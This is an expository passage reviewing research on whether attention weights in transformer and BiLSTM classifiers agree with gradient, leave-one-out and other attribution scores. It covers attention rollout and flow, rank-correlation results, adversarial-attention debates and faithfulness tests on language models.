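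## Measured agreement in multi-layer transformers

Attention and gradients agree much more in some multi-layer transformers than in others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) compared them in two six-layer transformers and found moderate agreement in one and hardly any in the other.

### Raw attention, layer by layer

The first model predicts whether a verb will be singular or plural from the part of the sentence before it. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key", while "cabinets" is misleading. The model has 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers, and is 96% accurate. The second model is a version of DistilBERT that classifies film-review sentences from SST-2.

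For each layer, Abnar and Zuidema averaged the attention from [CLS] over the heads and calculated its Spearman correlation with a gradient score. The table gives the mean correlations over 2,000 test sentences for the verb model and 100 for DistilBERT. They report only four layers for DistilBERT.

| Layer | Verb model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.16 | – |
| 3 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
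| 4 | 0.00 | – |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

If the scores were normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.46 would mean that attention weights and gradient scores rank about 66% of token pairs in the same order. A correlation of 0.09 would mean 53%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

The verb model's results roughly fit the analysis of two layers. Attention in the first layer applies to vectors that each come from a single word, and attention in the last layer feeds directly into the vector that the classifier uses. The middle layers have neither advantage. In the examples that Abnar and Zuidema plotted, the attention weights above layer 3 were also nearly uniform, so the correlation of 0.46 in layer 6 is a little surprising. Apparently the small differences between the weights still partly follow the gradient.

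Mixing before the attention layer can't explain the low value in DistilBERT's first layer, because no mixing has happened yet. A more likely reason is that little of the information that determines the label moves directly from a word to [CLS] in the first layer and stays there. Most of it could reach [CLS] by routes through later layers, which the first layer's [CLS] weights don't describe.

The correlations also vary widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in the verb model's last layer and 0.21 in DistilBERT's. If DistilBERT's correlations were normally distributed around their mean of 0.09, about a third of the sentences would have a negative one. The mean is still distinguishable from zero, because its standard error for 100 sentences is about 0.02.

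The paper's main text doesn't say whether the gradient score keeps its sign. If it does, attention could agree with the size of the effects more closely than these correlations show. By the earlier rule for signed scores, if three quarters of the tokens had a positive score, the signed correlation would be roughly half the unsigned one. DistilBERT's 0.09 would then correspond to an unsigned correlation of roughly 0.18, which is still weak. With a more even split between positive and negative scores, the unsigned correlation could be much higher.

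In small models, too, agreement may be higher in the first layer than in later ones. Lopardo and colleagues used first-layer attention when they measured its correlation with LIME for one review in a six-layer classifier (−0.42, or 0.67 in absolute values). Their results therefore don't show how well the last layer's weights, which researchers usually display, would agree.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

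Abnar and Zuidema's main proposal was to trace attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. They describe two ways of doing this. Both start from the attention matrix $M_\ell$ of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, in which each row contains the weights from one position to all the others. To account for the residual connection, they mix this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix:

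$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} M_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I.$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ gives one score per input token, and the scores add up to 1. Each score is the sum of the weights of all paths from [CLS] back to that token, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

This example uses a two-layer model and a made-up text containing only [CLS] and "superb". The last two columns include the residual connection.

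| Attention from | To [CLS] | To "superb" | To [CLS], with residual | To "superb", with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], first layer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "superb", first layer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| [CLS], last layer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

One path to "superb" stays at [CLS] in the last layer and goes to "superb" in the first. The other goes to "superb" in the last layer and stays there. The rollout scores are

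$$\text{superb: } 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.52, \qquad \text{[CLS]: } 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes, and asks how much could flow from [CLS] in the last layer to a given input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so

$$\text{superb: } \min(0.7, 0.4) + \min(0.3, 0.8) = 0.7, \qquad \text{[CLS]: } \min(0.7, 0.6) + \min(0.3, 0.2) = 0.8.$$

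Flow ranks [CLS] first, while rollout ranks "superb" first. The flow scores don't add up to 1 because each token's maximum flow is calculated as if that token had the whole network to itself. With more layers, paths can share connections, so adding up the smallest weight on each path no longer works, and flow needs a maximum-flow algorithm. This makes it slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

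Rollout is closely related to the product $(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$ from the two-layer analysis, but it replaces each matrix of derivatives with the attention matrix and divides by two in every layer. In the earlier three-token example, the total amounts that reached the final [CLS] vector were 0.94 for "film" and 1.65 for "superb". Dividing by four gives their rollout scores, 0.24 and 0.41. The last layer's attention weight on "film" was twice its weight on "superb", so rollout corrects the order in that example.

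It does so only because the example satisfied rollout's assumptions. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer, and it ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward networks, layer normalisation and the final layer that computes the label. A word can therefore have a high rollout score because much of it reaches [CLS], even if the classifier doesn't use what arrives.

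### How much rollout and flow help

Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods with the gradient score and with blank-out, a relative of leave-one-out that replaces a token with a placeholder and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class. These are the mean Spearman correlations for layer 6:

| Score | Verb model, gradient | Verb model, blank-out | DistilBERT, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
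| Raw attention | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

In the verb model, both methods improve agreement with blank-out far more than agreement with the gradient, so how useful rollout appears varies with the score used for comparison. Because blank-out tests what happens when a token is removed, its result is good evidence that rollout finds the words this model's predictions depend on.

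DistilBERT hardly benefits. A Spearman correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 55% of pairs in the same order, two percentage points more than raw attention. With 100 sentences and standard deviations of about 0.2, even the direction of the difference is somewhat uncertain. Combining all the layers and adding the residual connection in this simple way is not enough to restore agreement in a pretrained model.

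Some of the verb model's figures also depend on where [CLS] ranks. In the first layer, rollout halves every word's attention weight and adds 0.5 to the weight of [CLS], so the words keep their order and [CLS] moves to the top. Yet the mean correlation with the gradient falls from 0.53 for raw attention to 0.22 for rollout, and the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 to 0.32. The rankings must therefore have included [CLS], and its change in position must account for the entire drop.

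This is plausible for short sentences. If two rankings of ten tokens agree perfectly, moving the last token to first place in one of them lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.45.

The part of the [CLS] score that comes only from residual connections halves with each layer, from 1/2 after the first to 1/64 after the sixth, so [CLS] can fall in the ranking. This drop, rather than better tracing of the words, may explain some of the rise in rollout's correlation from 0.22 in layer 1 to 0.54 in layer 6. Recomputing the correlation without [CLS] would show how much of the rise it explains.

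Rollout could also include more of each layer. For instance, it could use the weighted vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in place of the attention weights, and measure the strength of the residual connection instead of assuming that it is one half. GlobEnc (2022) and its successors extend rollout in this direction, with value norms, residual connections and layer normalisation. In principle this should bring the scores closer to the gradient, which depends on the same parts of the model. But lengths leave out direction, so such scores could still disagree with a signed gradient score. One can't tell from the low correlations of plain rollout in DistilBERT which of the missing parts matters most.

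### Rollout against five attribution methods

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested rollout in DistilBERT on more data. They trained three copies of the model on each of five datasets and explained 500 test examples per copy. For comparison, they trained BiLSTM classifiers like those of Jain and Wallace and used those models' raw attention weights. *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer paper from 2022, reports the same correlations.

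The other scores came from integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the words. The two SHAP methods are based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among several contributors. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, so both methods approximate them. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives mean values of Kendall's $\tau$ for the two sentiment datasets.

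| Score compared with attention | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Deep-SHAP | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

(The IMDB figures leave out reviews of more than 240 tokens, which are about 22% of the dataset.)

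All of these correlations are low. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* mentions similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, so the choice of Kendall's $\tau$ doesn't explain the low values. The SST-2 values for DistilBERT are also in line with Abnar and Zuidema's. Their Spearman correlation of 0.13 for rollout would correspond to a $\tau$ of about 0.09, assuming normal distributions.

Neither paper tested the plain gradient, though. The integrated gradients path started from padding tokens here, and most of it lies far from the real text. In a deep network, the gradients along it can differ a lot from the gradient at the text itself. A gradient norm might agree better with attention, as one would expect in a one-layer classifier.

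All five methods also naturally produce signed scores. If the word rankings kept the signs, that might partly explain why the BiLSTM values on SST-2 are so far below the 0.4 that Jain and Wallace measured with an unsigned score.

Averaged over all five datasets and methods, $\tau$ is 0.17 for DistilBERT, which has six layers, and 0.18 for the BiLSTM, which has a single layer of attention. This isn't a clean test of depth, because the DistilBERT figure uses rollout, which includes every layer's weights, while the BiLSTM figure uses raw weights. The BiLSTM also mixes words before its attention layer, so it had already lost much of the one-layer agreement.

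The models differ in how much the other methods agree with each other. Excluding pairs that share an algorithm, the average $\tau$ between these methods is 0.43 in the BiLSTM and only 0.11 in DistilBERT. On SST-2, the $\tau$ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT drops from 0.87 in the BiLSTM to 0.05 in DistilBERT. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity, drop from 0.81 to 0.04 on SST-2.

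In DistilBERT, rollout agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with one another (0.17 against 0.11). A low $\tau$ in this model therefore can't show that the attention score is the one at fault. Neely and colleagues argue from such results that rank correlation shouldn't be used to test explanations at all.

They also tried attention flow, whose average $\tau$ with the SHAP approximations was 0.17. One might have hoped for closer agreement, since other researchers had shown that attention flow is itself a Shapley value explanation.

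### Tasks that need attention more

The same experiments allow a rough check of whether agreement is better where the model relies more on selective attention. Neely and colleagues report DistilBERT's accuracy with both uniform attention weights and the usual softmax weights. For two of the other datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and for the Quora dataset it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. The last column gives the average of the five values of $\tau$ between rollout and the other methods.

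| Dataset | Accuracy, uniform attention | Accuracy, softmax attention | Mean $\tau$ with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 59.9% | 77.9% | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 77.0% | 87.1% | 0.17 |
| Quora | 83.2% | 88.8% | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 82.3% | 84.2% | 0.10 |
| IMDB | 87.9% | 89.0% | 0.19 |

On the first four datasets, $\tau$ falls as the benefit of softmax attention shrinks. This makes sense, since training then gains less from giving important words larger weights. But IMDB has the smallest benefit and the second-highest $\tau$, and five datasets are too few to establish a relationship.

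Sentiment classification may be a poor task for studying attention in transformers. In the check, the selective weights add at most two percentage points of accuracy on SST-2 and IMDB, and much of the published evidence comes from these two datasets.

### Gradients with respect to the attention weights

More recent work has tended to combine attention with gradients instead of correlating the two. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compares several such explanations on text classification. Attention-only explanations performed notably worse than those based on gradients or on changes to the input.

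The paper also describes a preliminary look at selected sentences, in which raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values, which measure what tokens contribute jointly. The gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated better, and in more layers and heads.

In a one-layer classifier that gradient is the readout $f_t$, so the result suggests that information about the values, which the attention weights omit, is more useful than the weights themselves. But a few selected sentences can't establish this, and an interaction value for a set of tokens differs from a score for one token.

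### Language models used as classifiers

Many people now classify text by giving a large language model an instruction and a list of possible answers. These models have many more layers than DistilBERT, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A limited search found no direct comparison of attention weights with gradient scores in such classifiers. The closest evidence it found compares attention with the effect of deleting text.

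Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, wanted to know whether open models can explain closed ones, whose attention weights outsiders can't see. Their main dataset was BoolQ, which consists of passages with true-or-false questions. The model's output is the log-odds of the two answers,

$$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}),$$

which plays the same role as $f$ in a two-class classifier. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$, for 27,516 deletions from 3,270 prompts.

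A sentence's attention score is the sum of the attention weights from the last position, where the model predicts its answer, to the sentence's tokens. The paper combined the weights over all heads and layers by taking the mean, the maximum or rollout. It used five open models: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 14 billion. It compared each model's attention with the effects of deletions in other models.

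The table gives the median $r^2$, which is the square of Pearson's correlation and measures the share of the variance that attention explains.

| Attention combined by | Signed effect, all sentences | Size of effect, all sentences | Size of effect, passage only | Passage only, adjusted for sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| Maximum | 0.002 | 0.118 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
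| Rollout | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

Attention is almost useless for predicting the signed effect. This is unsurprising, since attention weights have no sign. The signed values were also low on three other benchmarks, with medians of at most 0.053. (For tasks with more than two answers, the researchers used a version of $r^2$ for several outputs at once.)

Mean attention predicts the size of the effect somewhat better, with an $r^2$ of 0.199, or a correlation of about 0.45. Part of this correlation comes from the question, which receives the most attention and also has the largest effect when deleted. Among the passage sentences, which a reader of a heatmap would want to compare, the correlation is about 0.37. Longer sentences have more tokens to sum attention over, and adjusting for length reduces the correlation to about 0.34.

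These correlations pool sentences from all the prompts, so they don't measure how well attention ranks the sentences within one prompt and aren't directly comparable with the earlier values of $\tau$. Chlenski and colleagues report correlations within prompts only for signed effects, and those lie between −0.02 and −0.05. They also tested single words, which is closer to a token score. On 10,000 word deletions, attention explained at most 0.3% of the variance in the signed effects, and they give no figure for the size of the effects.

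Attention might predict the effects of deletions better within the same model. Mean attention is very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, so one model's attention is a fair substitute for another's. But it isn't a perfect one. If two models' attention scores have a correlation of 0.95, and the first model's attention has a correlation of 0.45 with the effects in the second, then the second model's own attention can have any correlation with those effects in the range

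$$0.95 \times 0.45 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.95^2)(1 - 0.45^2)},$$

which runs from about 0.15 to 0.7.

They also measured how far each deletion moved the model's final vector. For passage sentences, this distance in one model explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of the deletion's effect in another, about three times as much as mean attention did. Differences between the models are therefore unlikely to be the main problem, since the effects are fairly predictable across models and attention predicts them only weakly.

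The implication for gradients is less clear, because deleting a whole sentence from a prompt is a large change, and the linear estimate behind gradient times embedding may be poor for such changes. Attention could therefore agree better or worse with the gradient than it does with deletions.

Rollout, which helped in the verb model, does worst here at predicting the size of the effect. It is also nearly uncorrelated with the other two ways of combining attention ($r^2$ at most 0.054). Abnar and Zuidema had warned of a likely cause. When positions can attend only to earlier ones, the first tokens can receive attention from every position, and multiplying the matrices increases their advantage with each layer. The attention sinks in current language models should make this worse. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can reach, but Chlenski and colleagues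 don't mention such a correction when they describe their rollout.

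## What agreement or disagreement says about an explanation

The correlations measured in BiLSTM classifiers and transformers are mostly low. To conclude from them that attention weights don't explain predictions, one needs three premises:

- If attention weights explain a prediction, words with larger weights matter more to it.
- Gradient and leave-one-out scores show how much each word matters.
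- Two scores that both show how much words matter rank the words in a similar order.

Two methods can rank words differently and both be right, because "how much a word matters" has more than one meaning. Take the text "superb superb film" in a one-layer classifier, with attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and readouts of 3, 3 and 0. The output is 2.4. Detached gradient times embedding gives each "superb" a score of 1.2 and "film" a score of 0, and these scores correctly divide up the output. Deleting one "superb" lowers the output by only 0.4, because the other one remains, while deleting "film" raises it by 0.6, so "film" matters most by the size of the leave-one-out score.

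Jain and Wallace compare attention with gradients and other measures without treating any of them as the truth that attention has to match. They say these measures are not necessarily ideal and can be hard for people to interpret in nonlinear networks. They argue that practitioners should be cautious because attention correlates poorly with several of these measures at once. This is a weaker claim than the title "Attention is not Explanation".

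### Shuffled and adversarial attention

Jain and Wallace also ran two tests of their other proposal, that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. In the simpler test, they kept the encoder's vectors, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, and measured the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had a large weight.

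"Attention is not Explanation" also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original attention weights but change the prediction by at most 0.01. It measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69, and for many texts the divergence was close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 with both.

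The formula for the output shows why such weights are easy to find. With the vectors fixed, replacing the weights $\alpha_t$ by $\tilde\alpha_t$ changes the output before the sigmoid by

$$\tilde f - f = \sum_t (\tilde\alpha_t - \alpha_t)\, f_t.$$

If all the readouts are similar, as they tend to be when the encoder mixes words, almost any weights give the same output. Different weights can also give the same output when the readouts differ. In the earlier five-token example, putting 88% of the attention on "neat" and 12% on "the" still gives an output of 0.44, with no attention on "dull" or "superb".

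In that example, attention and the L2 norm of the gradient rank the tokens identically. Adversarial weights can therefore exist even when attention agrees perfectly with a gradient score, so the two parts of Jain and Wallace's case need to be assessed separately.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation experiment convincing but dispute the experiment with alternative weights.

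Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace changed them by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, and a two-class model outputs a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result.

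They then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. This worked on the two-class datasets, but the attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights did. Bastings and Filippova still take this result as a sign that attention isn't always a faithful explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the model needed attention. With uniform weights, the BiLSTM's F1 score fell by less than one point on AG News, 20 Newsgroups and SST. They dropped the two news datasets because, they argued, attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. This affects the correlation experiment too, because its lowest values of $\tau$, about 0.1, came from 20 Newsgroups. But unneeded attention can't explain all the low values, since $\tau$ was also only about 0.4 on the diabetes notes, where uniform weights lowered F1 by seven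 points.

Their most interesting test moves the attention weights to a different model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and takes a weighted average of the results, with weights from various sources. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
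| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights work better than the weights the simple network learns for itself, which would be hard to explain if the BiLSTM's weights had no connection with the words at their positions. On SST and IMDB, the alternative weights work worse than uniform ones, so they don't describe which words matter as well as the original weights do. But on the anemia notes, the alternative weights work just as well as the originals.

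The test doesn't show that the weights are faithful to the BiLSTM. Weights can help another model find useful words even if the BiLSTM's own prediction depends on information that its encoder has moved to other positions. The BiLSTM also processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so the weights can pass on information about context that the simple network couldn't get otherwise. For example, the weight on "superb" might be low when the text contains "not superb".

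### When attribution methods disagree with each other

In DistilBERT, the comparison scores disagree with each other, so it is hard to argue that they show how much each word matters. The mean $\tau$ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT is 0.14 on IMDB and 0.05 on SST-2. Neely and colleagues point out that if agreement were the criterion, at most one of the methods they tested could be close to the ideal. They reject the criterion rather than accept that conclusion.

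*A Song of (Dis)agreement* adds two objections. There may be no single correct ranking, because when two words contradict each other, neither is clearly more important. Explanations can also look alike even when their rankings are uncorrelated. For one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average $\tau$ between them was 0.01.

Using Pearson's correlation could change the conclusion in such a case, because one dominant word can push the correlation close to 1, but it made little difference to the paper's overall results.

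A defender of the criterion can reply that the original verdict concerned BiLSTMs, where the other methods do agree on single texts. The $\tau$ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT is 0.73 on IMDB and 0.87 on SST-2. Even LIME, which uses no gradients, has a $\tau$ with integrated gradients of 0.65 on IMDB and 0.50 on SST-2. Attention is the outlier, since its $\tau$ with these three methods is only 0.11 to 0.25.

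This reply does not hold when the input is a pair of texts. On SNLI, the BiLSTM's attention agrees more with DeepLIFT (0.32) than integrated gradients (0.25) or LIME (0.17) do.

For DistilBERT, the defender can point out that disagreement between two methods limits how well a third score can agree with both, but the limit isn't very strict. If methods A and B order a pair of words differently, any third ranking C without ties must disagree with one of them about that pair. Counting all the pairs gives

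$$\frac{\tau_{CA} + \tau_{CB}}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \tau_{AB}}{2}.$$

Although integrated gradients and DeepLIFT barely agree with each other ($\tau_{AB} = 0.05$), a third ranking could still have an average $\tau$ of 0.52 with them. Attention rollout averages about 0.09 on SST-2, and the disagreement between the two methods doesn't make a value that low unavoidable. Their disagreement does remove the reason to want high agreement, because a compromise between two conflicting rankings need not be faithful to the model.

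According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribution methods disagree because they make different mathematical assumptions, such as which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the real input, and what it means for a word to be absent. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which properties one wants an explanation to have. They also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods and four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

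On this view, whether a heatmap should agree with leave-one-out scores depends on what the heatmap is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show which words the prediction would change without, leave-one-out is a sensible comparison and a low correlation counts against the heatmap. Deletion is the wrong comparison if the heatmap is supposed to show how much of the output each word accounts for. In "superb superb film", for example, deleting one "superb" may barely change the output because the other remains, even though both contribute to it.

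### Agreement by construction

High agreement doesn't establish that attention explains a prediction either. The attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, so the agreement values of 0.65 to 0.81 for the averaging encoder don't come from two independent measurements.

A model can also be deliberately trained to put less attention on chosen words even though its predictions demonstrably rely on them. Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that does this. The one-layer formula suggests how this is possible, since a word with a weight of 0.01 and a readout of 300 still adds 3 to the output. An encoder can also copy the word's information to positions that get more attention.

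### Removing attention weights

Some tests involve changing part of the computation and observing what happens to the prediction, rather than comparing explanations. Serrano and Smith did this by removing vectors from the attention-weighted average in classifiers with five or ten classes. They describe the test as a low standard because it checks only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter, not whether it identifies the words that matter.

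The first experiment removed one vector at a time from models that attend to whole sentences. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. In another 8% to 12%, removing the highest-weighted vector changed the class but removing the random one did not.

The main test removed vectors in ranked order until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. The test compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

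In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In 10 of these models, it needed fewer in more than half of the texts. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

Serrano and Smith take the gradient with respect to each attention weight, whereas the rest of this comparison uses the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. In a two-class model with one attention layer, their gradient equals the readout $f_t$. Unlike the embedding gradient, it doesn't contain the factor $\alpha_t$, so a word with almost no attention can rank first. Their result shows that readouts are better than attention weights at identifying which vectors a prediction depends on, but not that embedding gradients identify the important words.

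The test also favours signed scores. In the five-token example, attention ranks "dull" first, and removing it raises the output from 0.44 to 1.40, further from a change of class. If tokens continue to be removed in order of attention, the output stays positive until only "the" is left. The readouts rank "superb" first, and removing that one word lowers the output to −0.41, which changes the class. "Dull" has a large effect, as its attention weight suggests, but in the wrong direction for this test. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that one could define importance more broadly, as influence towards any class.

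### Checking the direction of an effect

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, test direction separately. They argue that a faithful explanation should show both how important a word is and whether it supports or opposes the prediction. Their test takes the word $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value and removes it. The change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ is

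$$\Delta C = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\hat y \mid x \setminus x^*).$$

The explanation fails for that text if the score $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Since attention weights are always positive, attention fails whenever the word with the most attention opposes the prediction, as "dull" does in the five-token example.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, averaging over three ways of removing a word. Methods whose scores are always positive, such as raw attention, did worst. Multiplying attention weights by their gradients greatly reduced the number of failures. The common faithfulness measures they compared, which are mostly based on the size of effects, didn't detect the problem.

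In a one-layer classifier, multiplying an attention weight by its gradient gives $\alpha_t f_t$, which is Jain and Wallace's score with its sign restored. Including the readout $f_t$ therefore corrects much of the error in the attention weights here, as it does in Serrano and Smith's test.

Scoring each word by its attention weight times its readout can still mislead. Suppose a text has two words, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and readouts of 1 and 5. The output is 1.4, and the first word has the higher score (0.9 against 0.5). Yet deleting that word raises the output to 5, because all the attention then goes to the second word.

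How much these failures count against attention depends on how one reads a heatmap. The missing sign will mislead someone who takes a dark colour to mean "this word supports the label", but not someone who takes it to mean "this word has a strong influence, in one direction or the other". Even for the second reader, attention may still be wrong about the strength. The evidence for text comes from LSTM and convolutional classifiers, and Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images.

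### Faithfulness tests on language models

More recent tests cover language models used as classifiers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared last-layer attention with gradient methods in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Sufficiency measures how well the model's output is preserved when words are kept at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be kept, and the other words' embeddings are set to zero. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when words are removed with those probabilities instead. Higher values are better on both measures.

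Earlier versions of these measures used the scores directly as the probabilities of keeping each word, so a method with higher average scores kept more words. On IMDB, random scores kept 80 words on average while attention kept 17, and random scores did much better on sufficiency. Huang and Chan fix this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected share of kept words the same for every method, then combining the results for shares from 5% to 95%.

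The table shows the two sentiment datasets, with the results averaged over both models.

| Measure and dataset | Attention | Plain gradient | Gradient times embedding | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, IMDB | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Sufficiency, SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Comprehensiveness, IMDB | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
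| Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Attention does at least as well as the gradient scores in three of the four rows. The margins are too small to call it the better method, but these results don't support the idea that attention must be less faithful than gradients because the two disagree. Gradients compare better on other tasks in the study. On BoolQ, for example, the plain gradient had a comprehensiveness of 2.22 in one model, and attention had 1.57.

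On SST-2, random scores beat attention and all three gradient scores in the table on comprehensiveness, in both models, which is a reason to be wary of all the numbers. Huang and Chan also note that the methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words are kept. They can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

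The comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ may also partly reflect how the model reacts to unfamiliar input, not just the effect of the missing words. A score of 1 means that the output moved as far as it does when all the embeddings are zero, so a score of 2.22 means that removing some of the words moved the output more than twice as far as removing all of them. Texts with some embeddings set to zero are unlike anything the model saw in training, a concern that Bastings and Filippova raise about removal tests in general.

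### Explaining a prediction or describing a component

Bastings and Filippova think the debate has been about the wrong method. They observe that researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the explanation is usually meant for a model developer, who needs it to be faithful. Attribution methods exist for this purpose. Most of them account for the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in it.

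They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, because if gradients are good enough to be the standard, researchers might as well use them directly. Doing so is fairly convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

The argument is persuasive about what the two kinds of score are designed to measure, but a score can cover the whole computation and still do badly in a removal test. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular attribution method and accept that some are unreliable. They add that a list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense, because it can't show how words interact.

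Bastings and Filippova see other uses for attention. One is to study what attention heads do, and researchers have identified transformer heads with distinct functions. For this purpose, the weights don't have to agree with gradients, because a weight of 0.6 is an accurate measure of how much of a value vector goes into a head's average, whatever happens to that average afterwards. Attention may also suit other users. Bastings and Filippova mention a study in which attention trained with human guidance helped people complete a task faster.

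*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the cases where the model had the strongest tendency to use the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight at the moment of decision of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention a routing signal that doesn't directly indicate which information the model uses. The weights describe where the attention heads drew information from, but they are too similar across the two outcomes to explain why the model followed the instruction in some cases and not in others.
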